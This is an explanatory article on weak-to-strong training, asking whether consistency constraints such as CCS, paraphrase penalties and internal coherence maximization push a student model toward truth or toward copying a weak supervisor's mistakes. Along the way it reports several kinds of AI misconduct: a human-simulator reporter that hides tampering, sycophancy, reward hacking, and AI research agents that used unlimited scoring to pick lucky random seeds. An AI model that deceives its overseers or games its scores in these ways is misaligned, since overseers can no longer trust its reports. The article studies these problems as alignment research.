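# Consistency constraints in weak-to-strong training: do they favour truth or the supervisor's beliefs?

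## What a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a capable AI model (the student) learns from labels given by a less capable person or model (the weak supervisor). The supervisor answers a set of questions, getting some wrong, and the student trains on those answers. Researchers study this arrangement because AI companies already use human judgements to steer their models, and those judgements become less reliable as the models' work becomes harder to check. For example, someone who cannot follow a million lines of code may still have to say whether the code is safe to run.

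A strong student trained on a weaker supervisor's labels might learn from them which task to perform, then use its own, better abilities to perform it. Its answers would then be more accurate than the supervisor's. It might instead learn to predict what the supervisor would say, including its mistakes, which is called supervisor imitation. One proposed way to encourage the first outcome is a consistency constraint, which is a rule linking the labels of related statements, such as "a claim and its negation cannot both be true". How much such a rule could add depends on how much the weak labels leave undetermined.

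### The experiment and its yardstick

Most later work copies a design from OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had no superhuman model to supervise, so they used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They first fine-tuned the small model (trained it further on one task) with ground-truth labels, which are labels taken as correct. The small model then labelled new questions, and its answers, some of them wrong, became the weak labels. The student was the large model in its base form, trained only on large amounts of text, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the weak labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on ground-truth labels. Its accuracy gives a rough ceiling for what the student might have reached with a perfect supervisor.

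The usual score is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student does only as well as its supervisor, a PGR of 1 means it does as well as the comparison model, and a negative PGR means it does worse than its supervisor.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supervise a student with 14 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions where the model must judge whether a proposed answer is right, the supervisor scored 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the comparison model 93.4%. The student therefore gained 13.2 points out of a possible 28.7, a PGR of 0.46. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the supervisor was about as accurate (64.9%), but the student reached only 65.9%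 against the comparison model's 89.9%, a PGR of 0.04. So the supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a student will gain from its labels.

The original results were similarly uneven. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Across 22 language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap after plain fine-tuning. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero for the weakest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Results were worst in reward modelling, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot replies a human rater will prefer, and students usually recovered about 10% of the gap. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, reproduced the basic effect outside OpenAI with a Llama 3 student and a much smaller Qwen supervisor, finding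 a positive PGR on all 21 language datasets that left any room for improvement.

Part of the gap between training on weak labels and training on correct ones remains. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports that people spent a week tuning four earlier methods and reached a best performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 on chat preferences. AI agents working on the same problem reached 0.97, but they could score their attempts against the held-out labels without limit. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports no statistically significant gain from a trial on the production model Claude Sonnet 4. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) came close to the performance of ground-truth training by discarding doubtful weak labels, though they first had to train their filter on correct labels from related benchmarks.

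### Random slips and systematic errors

Two supervisors can have the same accuracy and teach different things. Suppose each labels 1,000 true-or-false questions and gets 900 right. The first makes careless mistakes at random. The second believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, and mislabels all 100 questions that depend on this belief. The second supervisor is making a systematic error, which means it errs in the same direction every time the question comes up.

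A student that always answered truthfully would match 900 of the 1,000 labels in either case. With the careless supervisor, no rule based on the content of the questions can predict labels on new questions better than answering truthfully, because nothing about a question shows whether the supervisor will slip on it. With the second supervisor, a student can do better by learning the misconception about falling objects. It would then match all 1,000 labels and continue to match the supervisor's labels on new questions.

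Burns and colleagues tested this contrast. They recorded the internal activations of a mid-sized model on SciQ and trained small classifiers on them, giving each supervisor only some of the features available to its student. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor's errors exactly, and it barely improved on the supervisor. The researchers then took correct labels and flipped them at random until their accuracy matched that of the earlier supervisors. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. A third version added random flips to the labels of an easily copied supervisor. The students recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips, because training averaged out the flips but kept the supervisor's own errors.

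A more extreme test added a sentence to every prompt stating the supervisor's verdict, so the strong model could copy it with almost no work. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002.

A weak supervisor's errors outside the laboratory are unlikely to be purely random. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that weak teachers often have systematic biases. One of its test sets is Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures in which water birds mostly appear against water. A supervisor that relies on the background will consistently mislabel gulls pictured in forests. More labels from the same supervisor do not fix such errors. In the regression framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on weak labels does not produce a consistent estimator, so the student's answers need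 not converge on the correct ones however much data it sees. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different mathematical model and similarly finds that the student improves at first, then levels off at a point that depends on the supervisor's bias.

### Why the labels leave the question open

The reasoning behind the falling-objects example is general. Write $w(x)$ for the supervisor's answer to question $x$, $t(x)$ for the true answer and $f(x)$ for the student's. Training on weak labels adjusts the student to reduce the average mismatch, or loss,

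$$L(f) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \ell\big(f(x), w(x)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is smallest when the two answers agree. A perfect imitator has $f = w$ and reaches the lowest loss possible. A perfectly truthful student has $f = t$ and pays a penalty on every question where the supervisor is wrong. The two tie only if the supervisor never errs. An imitator therefore always fits the weak labels at least as well as a truthful student, and a low training loss is no evidence of truthfulness.

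Someone who sees only the labels can't separate the true values from the errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) treats each label as a number equal to the true value plus an error. A label of 7 could be a true value of 7 with no error, or a true value of 5 with an error of 2. If the true value changes by any amount and the error changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, the label stays the same.

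Extra supervisors give limited help, because comparing their labels reveals how their errors differ but not an error they all share. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds with the same questions and the same labels from two supervisors. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels is more accurate than that supervisor in one world and less accurate in the other. Any procedure without access to correct labels will misjudge which of these has happened at least half the time in one of the two worlds. The proof covers squared loss and a restricted class of linear students, so it does not exactly describe the fine-tuning of a language model, but the underlying shifting argument does not depend on those details.

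### The direct translator and the human simulator

The classic names for the two outcomes come from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks fine. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to forecast the picture correctly.

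The owners want to ask whether the diamond is really there, so they add a second component, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language. They train it on scenarios simple enough for people to label confidently, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenarios that people cannot follow.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of what is happening into human terms, so if the predictor represents the diamond as gone, the answer is "no". The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer. On the simple scenarios the person is right, so the two reporters give identical answers and have identical loss. Their answers differ when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, because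 the direct translator still reports it while the human simulator answers that nothing is wrong.

Christiano and colleagues mostly consider cases where the human labels contain no mistakes, and even there they find no guarantee that training would produce the direct translator. They add that when the labels do contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them. Weak-to-strong training faces this harder case by design, because the weaker supervisor's labels include mistakes.

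The students in the 2023 experiments had not learned during pretraining to predict the quirks of small language models, whereas a future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Burns and colleagues warn that this difference may make their results look better than they should.

### Why students beat their supervisors at all

Even if imitation fits the labels best, a student can achieve a positive PGR because it trains for a limited time on limited data and need not reach the lowest possible loss. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations: the student has greater capacity than its teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors.

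The measurements fit the last of these fairly well. In the reward-modelling task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy rise and then fall before the student had gone through the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment instead of at the end of training would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires ground-truth labels, which a real supervisor would lack. The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. A student that was always right would agree with a 70%-accurate supervisor on 70% of two-way questions, so any agreement beyond that must include copied errors. However, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, the opposite of what one would expect if only capacity for imitation mattered.

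What a student learns first seems to depend on what pretraining has made easy. A feature's salience is how readily a model separates examples by that feature when nothing tells it which feature to use. For instance, a language model trained on many online reviews will internally separate the favourable ones from the unfavourable ones. Burns and colleagues tried to increase salience by training reward-modelling students on the text of the chatbot replies, without the raters' preferences, before giving them any weak labels. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a comparison model that had received the same extra training.

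EleutherAI's Bayesian account is that the weak labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts with a prior, or initial leaning, towards the truth. Yao and colleagues offer some support for the idea that this leaning comes from pretraining. They tested hundreds of saved versions of two families of language models from different stages of pretraining, and found that the ability to surpass a weak supervisor was absent early on and then emerged fairly abruptly.

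This is encouraging only if the truth is the salient feature. The definition doesn't guarantee that, and for a model trained on human writing, what people believe about a subject could be just as salient as the facts. Researchers would therefore like another way to steer the model towards truth that doesn't require correct labels. Burns and colleagues suggest consistency as one property that the desired answers should have and that researchers may be able to measure without knowing which answers are right. But a supervisor's mistaken beliefs may also be consistent with each other. Does requiring a student's answers to be consistent favour truth over those beliefs?

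## How negation and paraphrase constraints are added to weak-label training

A consistency constraint can join weak-to-strong training as an extra term in the loss, one that grows when the student's answers to related questions conflict. With several constraints, the full objective is

$$L = L_{\text{weak}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{negation}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{paraphrase}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{exclusive}},$$

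where $L_{\text{weak}}$ measures disagreement with the weak labels and each $\lambda$ sets how heavily a constraint counts. Different research groups developed these terms, mostly for other purposes, and few have combined them.

### Weak labels and the student's confidence

The usual choice for $L_{\text{weak}}$ is cross-entropy. If the supervisor gives probability $w$ to the answer "yes" and the student gives probability $f$, the cross-entropy is

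$$\text{CE}(f, w) = -w \log f - (1-w)\log(1-f).$$

For a given $w$ it is lowest when $f = w$, so on its own it pulls the student towards imitation.

Burns and colleagues weakened this pull with an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for sticking to its own view:

$$L_{\text{weak}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f).$$

Here $\hat f$ is the student's current answer rounded to 0 or 1. The formula is equivalent to training on a blended label, $(1-\alpha)w + \alpha \hat f$. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value used for the largest students, the blended label is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the student barely moves. The researchers raised $\alpha$ gradually over the first fifth of training, which gave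 the student time to learn the task from the labels. They also set the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch became "yes", which assumes the two answers are about equally common.

In 2023, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, and the student copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. It slightly hurt smaller students. Later results are more modest. EleutherAI found that it beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets with an 8-billion-parameter student, which is weak evidence of a typical benefit (p = 0.135), although the 2023 results also suggest little effect at that size. When Lang and colleagues used a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, the confidence loss recovered 59%, 33% and 21% of the gap on three datasets, and some other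 loss did better on each. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the general idea some theoretical support by deriving larger weak-to-strong gains when the student's predictions are more confident.

The confidence loss is computed on each question separately, so it isn't a consistency constraint. It lets the student's answer differ from the supervisor's label even when that answer contradicts the student's other answers.

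### Negation

The standard negation term comes from an earlier paper with the same first author. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The training data are contrast pairs, each consisting of one question written twice, once with each of two opposite answers: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call the probabilities that these two statements are true $p^+$ and $p^-$. Exactly one of the statements is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1 and one of them should be close to 0. CCS has a penalty for each requirement:

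$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

Suppose $p^+ = 0.8$ and $p^- = 0.6$. The consistency penalty is $(0.8 - 0.4)^2 = 0.16$, the confidence penalty is $0.6^2 = 0.36$, and the total is 0.52. The probe uses no labels, and its answers were slightly more accurate on average than the models' own outputs.

Both penalties are necessary because each has a degenerate solution, meaning a way to reach zero loss without learning anything about the questions:

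| Probabilities given to every pair | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p^+ = 0.5,\ p^- = 0.5$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $p^+ = 0,\ p^- = 0$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $p^+ = 1,\ p^- = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A classifier that answers 0.5 everywhere satisfies the consistency term but not the confidence term, and one that rejects both statements satisfies only the confidence term. The classifier in the last row satisfies both terms by answering "yes" to every question. CCS makes this harder by subtracting the average activation of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and doing the same for "no", so that the probe can't simply detect the final word. In weak-to-strong training, the weak labels discourage this solution, because if about half of them are "no", a student that always answers "yes" has a high cross-entropy loss. The weak labels also determine which answers are marked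 true and which false, since a perfectly consistent labelling and its exact opposite have the same CCS loss.

The penalties don't indicate which of two conflicting answers is wrong. At $p^+ = 0.8$ and $p^- = 0.6$, a small reduction in $p^-$ lowers the total loss two and a half times as much as an equal reduction in $p^+$. If training adjusted only this pair, the model would end up at "yes", because it already leaned that way. If the correct answer is "no", the constraint has made the model more confidently wrong. Any correction has to come from what the model has learned about other questions, or from the labels.

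The choice of loss seems to matter less than the use of contrast pairs. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) tried other losses on the same pairs and found that several matched or exceeded the accuracy of CCS. They concluded that CCS works because of the paired data.

### Paraphrases, rival answers and comparisons

A paraphrase constraint penalises different answers to rewordings of one question. If the student gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$ to $k$ rewordings, with average $\bar p$, a simple version is their variance:

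$$L_{\text{paraphrase}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(p_j - \bar p)^2.$$

For answers of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the average is 0.7 and the penalty is about 0.047. A model can bring the penalty to zero by giving the same answer to every question, and this has happened in practice. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers first trained a model only to give matching answers to reworded questions about medical images. It learned to answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. Adding a cross-entropy loss on the correct answers prevented this. In weak-to-strong training, only the supervisor's labels would be available for that loss.

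Multiple-choice questions allow another rule. If exactly one of $K$ answers is right, their probabilities should add up to 1:

$$L_{\text{exclusive}} = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k - 1\Big)^2.$$

This constraint also needs a confidence term, because a student can satisfy the constraint by giving each of four answers a probability of 0.25. Burns and colleagues split multiple-choice questions into separate yes-or-no items, so their loss did not prevent a student from accepting two incompatible answers to the same question.

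For comparisons, such as which of two chatbot replies is better, the probability that A beats B should be one minus the probability that B beats A:

$$L_{\text{swap}} = \left[p(A > B) - (1 - p(B > A))\right]^2.$$

Some models satisfy this rule automatically. In the 2023 reward-modelling experiments, the student scored each reply separately and converted the difference between the two scores into a probability. Swapping the replies reverses the sign of the difference, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. Yet of all the tasks, students did worst on reward modelling. A supervisor that rates longer replies higher, for instance, does so in either order, and a student can copy that tendency without breaking the rule.

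Researchers who want to impose more complicated rules often use the semantic loss. A rule such as "exactly one of these statements is true" allows some combinations of true and false and forbids others. The semantic loss adds up the probability the model gives to the permitted combinations and takes the negative logarithm:

$$L_{\text{semantic}} = -\log \sum_{y \text{ obeys the rule}} \ \prod_{i:\,y_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\,y_i = 0} (1 - p_i).$$

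For the contrast pair with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, the permitted combinations are "only the first is true" ($0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$) and "only the second is true" ($0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$). These sum to 0.44, so the loss is about 0.82. Answering 0.5 to both still gives a loss of 0.69, so this single term favours confident answers as well as consistent ones.

However, the rule has to be correct. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), language models wrote the logical rules and the researchers added them to training through the semantic loss. Only one of the generated rules reduced the trained predictor's consistency, but the drop was 0.23. Rules that were too permissive did much less harm, and two of them led to small improvements.

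### Penalising the student, repairing the labels or training a probe

The same rules can be applied to the weak labels before training starts, instead of to the student through a penalty in the loss. Suppose a supervisor is 90% confident that a bridge is safe and, when asked separately, 60% confident that it is unsafe. These labels conflict, and the smallest correction is to flip the less confident one. If the bridge is unsafe, that label was correct, and flipping it makes both labels wrong.

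Better repairs use information from outside the labels. In *Data Consistency for Weakly Supervised Learning*, Arachie and Huang (2022) look for labels that are consistent with the weak sources and that a classifier can predict from features of the data. In one synthetic test they had ten weak sources, nine of which were near copies of the tenth. A majority vote labelled 62.5% of the examples correctly, because the copies mostly repeated the same errors, while their method labelled 79.0% correctly. The features helped because the researchers had built 200 of them to correlate with the true label. Features that correlated with the sources' shared errors would not have helped in this way.

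In weak-to-strong training, the strong model can supply the outside information. Lang and colleagues smooth the weak labels over a graph before fine-tuning. In one method developed by Wen and colleagues' AI agents, the untrained strong model compares two replies under several prompt wordings and in both orders. The method then estimates where the supervisor is unreliable, partly from how stable the strong model's preference is across those versions, and combines the supervisor's labels with the strong model's preferences to produce revised labels. This recovered 78% of the gap on chat preferences. When the researchers tried a version on Claude Sonnet 4, the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

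Probing means searching the strong model's activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, without changing the model. This takes little compute, but it can only find what such a direction captures. In the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, linear probes trained on ground-truth labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning.

In 2023 a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere tried to improve on CCS by adding other constraints to a probe. They called the method VINC, for variance, invariance and negative covariance, and VINC-S when it also uses labels as supervision. It looks for a direction $v$ of length 1 that maximises

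$$v^{\top}\left[a\,A_{\text{variance}} + b\,A_{\text{invariance}} + c\,A_{\text{negation}} + d\,A_{\text{supervision}}\right]v.$$

Each $A$ is a matrix of statistics computed from the activations. The variance term rewards a direction that spreads statements far apart, much as a confidence term does. The invariance term rewards similar scores for paraphrases, and the negation term rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation. The supervision term rewards a large gap between the average true and false statements among examples with trusted labels. The best direction is the leading eigenvector of the combined matrix, so a single calculation finds it, whereas CCS results can vary considerably between runs.

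The team tested the method on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer truthfully when it contained "Alice". They trained the probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached 0.648, compared with 0.630 for a simple probe built from labels alone. The paraphrase term might have helped slightly. The negation term made results worse, and none of the best settings included it. The team described the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful.

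### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training, a more recent method, fine-tunes a whole model to behave the same way under different versions of a prompt. The target is usually the model's own answer to a plain version of the prompt, so no supervisor is involved.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two forms of consistency training. One records the model's answer to a plain prompt and fine-tunes the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a distraction, such as a user's mistaken opinion or a trick meant to elicit a harmful reply. The other trains the model's internal activations to match across the two prompts. Both reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, about equally well. Matching answers worked much better against jailbreaks, cutting their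 success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one set of harmful requests. However, the researchers kept only training prompts that the model originally handled safely, and they warn that the same procedure could make a model consistently unsafe.

Other groups have since applied the constraint to different parts of the model or its behaviour. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) matches attention patterns or MLP activations, and reports results competitive with the earlier methods on a wider set of attacks. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) trains a model to give a suggested answer about as often as it would without the suggestion.

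*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four such methods by training two small models with each and testing them on both correct and wrong hints. The comparison is relevant to weak supervision because a hint like "I believe the answer is B" is similar to a supervisor's opinion. All four methods reduced how often the models followed wrong hints, but they reduced it about as much for correct hints, even on questions the models could not answer alone. The training objective favours this result because a model that ignores every hint has no inconsistency to penalise. The training placed hints before the answer options, and most of the trained models still followed hints placed after them.

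The outcome also depends on which behaviour a model starts with. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency training methods to 108 models deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. The training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. It usually made sycophancy worse, with only 12% to 42% of runs showing a decrease, depending on the method. They suggest that consistency pressure removes brittle behaviours and reinforces stable ones. Fine-tuning models on their own outputs without selecting for consistency also produced much of the improvement, so the consistency constraint may account for only part of it.

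### Slips average out and misconceptions remain

A simple calculation separates the errors that paraphrases can remove from those they can't. Suppose a supervisor holds a misconception that makes it wrong on 10% of questions, however anyone words them. On the other 90%, it slips at random on one label in five. The error rate of a single label is

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.20 = 0.28.$$

Suppose the supervisor labels five paraphrases of each question, slips independently on each, and the majority label is used. On a question outside the misconception, the majority is wrong only if the supervisor slips at least three times, which has a probability of about 0.058. The overall error rate falls to $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.058$, or 15.2%.

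| Paraphrases labelled | Error rate of the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% |
| 3 | 19.4% |
| 5 | 15.2% |
| 11 | 11.0% |
| Very many | Approaches 10% |

More paraphrases bring the error rate closer to 10% but never below it. A strong paraphrase penalty has much the same effect as the vote, because it makes the student give the same answer to all five versions, and the answer that best fits the five labels is the majority answer.

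The example assumes that slips are independent, which favours the paraphrase constraint. A supervisor that misunderstands an unfamiliar word will probably make the same mistake in several paraphrases, and if every slip recurred in all five versions, the error rate would stay at 28%. Ordinary fine-tuning also averages out random errors across different questions, as the 2023 experiments with randomly flipped labels showed, so a paraphrase penalty may partly duplicate that effect.

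The misconception can satisfy every constraint perfectly. Suppose the supervisor believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, and we ask it whether a bowling ball lands before a marble when both are dropped from the same height, ignoring air resistance. The supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0, so both CCS terms are zero. It answers every rewording the same way, so the paraphrase term is zero. When asked which object lands first, it names the ball whichever is mentioned first, so the swap term is also zero.

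A student that copies this misconception and one that always answers truthfully are both consistent, so their constraint penalties are zero whatever the values of $\lambda$. They differ only in cross-entropy, which is lower for the copying student, just as it was without the constraints. The confidence loss multiplies the truthful student's disadvantage by $1-\alpha$, a reduction of three quarters when $\alpha = 0.75$, but never makes the truthful student's loss the lower one.

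The constraints can therefore penalise a misconception only where the supervisor applies it inconsistently, for example if it answers correctly when a question mentions a feather and a hammer on the Moon. Otherwise, if training produces a truthful student, it must be for some other reason, such as pretraining having made the truth easier to learn.

### Experiments that combine the constraints with weak labels

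Two published experiments come close to testing the full objective. In preliminary work for the 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues had the strong model reword each training question, then trained it on weak labels with a penalty for answering the two versions differently. They found no improvement on a selected subset of the language tasks. They hadn't tuned the method carefully, and as they describe it, the supervisor did not label the rewordings separately, so there were no extra labels to average. EleutherAI took the result as some evidence against paraphrase constraints in general, but thought the idea worth revisiting with more capable models.

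The other experiment had a far better score. One of the methods that the AI agents of Wen and colleagues found for chat preferences recovered 93% of the gap. It starts by training a CCS probe on the strong model and using the weak labels to decide which of the probe's two answers means "better". It then fine-tunes the strong model on the weak labels, favouring examples on which probe and supervisor agree. Finally, it makes small random changes to the student and moves it towards those that raise the average of

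$$\big(1 - |p(A>B) - (1 - p(B>A))|\big) \times |2p(A>B) - 1|.$$

The first factor rewards answers that stay the same when the two replies are swapped, and the second rewards confidence. With $p(A>B) = 0.8$ and $p(B>A) = 0.6$, the reward is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, out of a maximum of 1.

This method combines weak labels with consistency, but the results don't show how much the consistency reward contributed. The method also reweights the training data, combines 16 separately trained students and averages each student's answers over both orders, and Wen and colleagues don't report a version without the consistency reward. The researchers also caught some of the agents using their unlimited scoring to pick lucky random seeds.

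No published experiment seems to have tested a negation penalty directly, by fine-tuning students on the same weak labels with and without it and comparing their accuracy. An informative experiment would use a supervisor with known misconceptions and report accuracy separately on the questions those misconceptions affect, because a higher overall score could come entirely from removing random errors.

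## How internal coherence maximization finds labels

Negation and paraphrase rules only link questions that are plainly versions of each other, and a supervisor's misconception can satisfy all of these rules. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) adds the broader requirement that a model should be able to predict each label from all the others, including labels on unrelated questions. It also uses no supervisor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025, revised January 2026), Wen, Ankner and colleagues start with unlabelled questions and a base model, then search for the set of labels that is most coherent by the model's own predictions. On several benchmarks, fine-tuning the model on those labels or putting them in its prompt as examples worked about as well as using ground-truth labels.

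The broader requirement responds to a weakness of CCS. Many features of a statement besides its truth can produce opposite, confident answers on contrast pairs, so a probe may find one of those instead.

### The score

ICM turns every task into a list of claims to label true or false. In a maths task, each claim is that a proposed solution is correct. In a comparison task, each claim is that one chatbot reply is better than another. The prompt ends with "I think this Claim is", and the model's answer is the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False" as the next word.

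To measure how well a label fits with the rest, ICM puts all the other claims and their labels in the prompt and reads off the probability that the model gives to the label in question. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$P(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the set of $N$ claims $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$, and $D \setminus (x_i, y_i)$ is the same set without claim $i$ and its label. Each term is zero if the model gives the label a probability of 1, and becomes more negative as that probability falls. The total is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model recognises.

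Labels can also be predictable for a bad reason. If every example in a prompt has the label "True", a language model will tend to answer "True" again whatever the next claim is. ICM therefore subtracts a count of inconsistencies:

$$I(D) = \sum_{i,\,j} c_{ij}, \qquad U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D).$$

The term $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the labels on claims $i$ and $j$ contradict each other and 0 if they don't. (Wen and colleagues' description of this term is ambiguous, but $I$ is a penalty only if the term is read this way.) The sum counts every pair in both orders, so each contradictory pair adds 2. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of mutual predictability.

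The consistency rule for comparisons is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. In maths, two solutions to the same problem can't both be right if their final answers differ. The researchers' short summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, gives a similar rule for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions: two different answers to one question can't both be correct.

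However, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the rule used on TruthfulQA was stronger than this. It required answers to share a label exactly when their ground-truth labels matched, which gave ICM outside information about which answers belong together, though not about whether they are true or false. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same ground-truth label. A model that recognises one of them as false automatically gets the other three right.

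### The search

With two possible labels per claim, the 2,560 training claims that Wen and colleagues used for TruthfulQA have more than $10^{770}$ possible labellings. ICM looks for a good one with a search based on simulated annealing, a technique that sometimes accepts a step that lowers the score, especially early on, so that it doesn't get stuck at the first passable solution. It works as follows:

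1. Choose eight claims, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another claim. It may already have a label, which gives the search a chance to correct earlier mistakes.
3. Put the other labelled claims in the prompt, and give the chosen claim whichever label the model finds more likely.
4. Repair any contradictions that the new label has created.
5. Calculate $\Delta$, the change in $U$. If $\Delta$ is positive, keep the new label set. Otherwise keep it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, and go back to the old set if it fails. Then return to step 2.

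$T$ is the temperature, which falls with the number of steps $n$:

$$T = \max\left(T_{\min},\ \frac{T_0}{1 + \beta \log n}\right).$$

At a high temperature the search accepts many changes that lower the score. As the temperature falls, it becomes more selective.

The repair step takes a contradictory pair, tries every consistent combination of labels for the two claims and selects the one with the highest $U$. In the published pseudocode, this combination replaces the old labels only if it raises $U$. The step then repeats with another contradictory pair, up to a fixed number of times. Repair comes before the decision in step 5 because a correct new label may contradict several wrong old ones. Without repair, the search might reject the new label when it should have changed the old ones.

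Wen and colleagues give these settings:

| Setting | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting labels | 8 | With none, the model doesn't understand the task. Starting with labels on every claim often traps the search in a poor solution |
| Extra sampling weight for unlabelled claims that share a rule with a labelled one | 100 times | Makes more use of the consistency rules |
| $\alpha$ | 50, or 20 to 30 if the search is slow | Higher values usually give better labels but cause more rejections |
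| $T_0$, $T_{\min}$, $\beta$ | 10, 0.01, 0.99 | Tolerates lower scores early and fewer of them later |

They adjust $\alpha$ based on how quickly the search adds labels, which requires no labelled validation data. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to infer the opinions of different countries and political groups. They kept $\alpha$ at 50 and used the same temperature settings across six models and four datasets.

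A high $\alpha$ slows the search. Every new label adds its own negative term to $P$, so $U$ falls unless the label makes the others more predictable. Suppose the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9 and nothing else changes. With $\alpha = 50$, the score falls by 5.3. The search would accept the label with a probability of 59% at the starting temperature of 10, but only 5% after 100 steps, when the temperature is about 1.8. With $\alpha = 20$, the probability after 100 steps would be 31%. The minimum temperature hardly matters, because $T$ is still about 0.7 after a million steps.

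### A toy case

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4. The sensible labelling is false, true, false, true.

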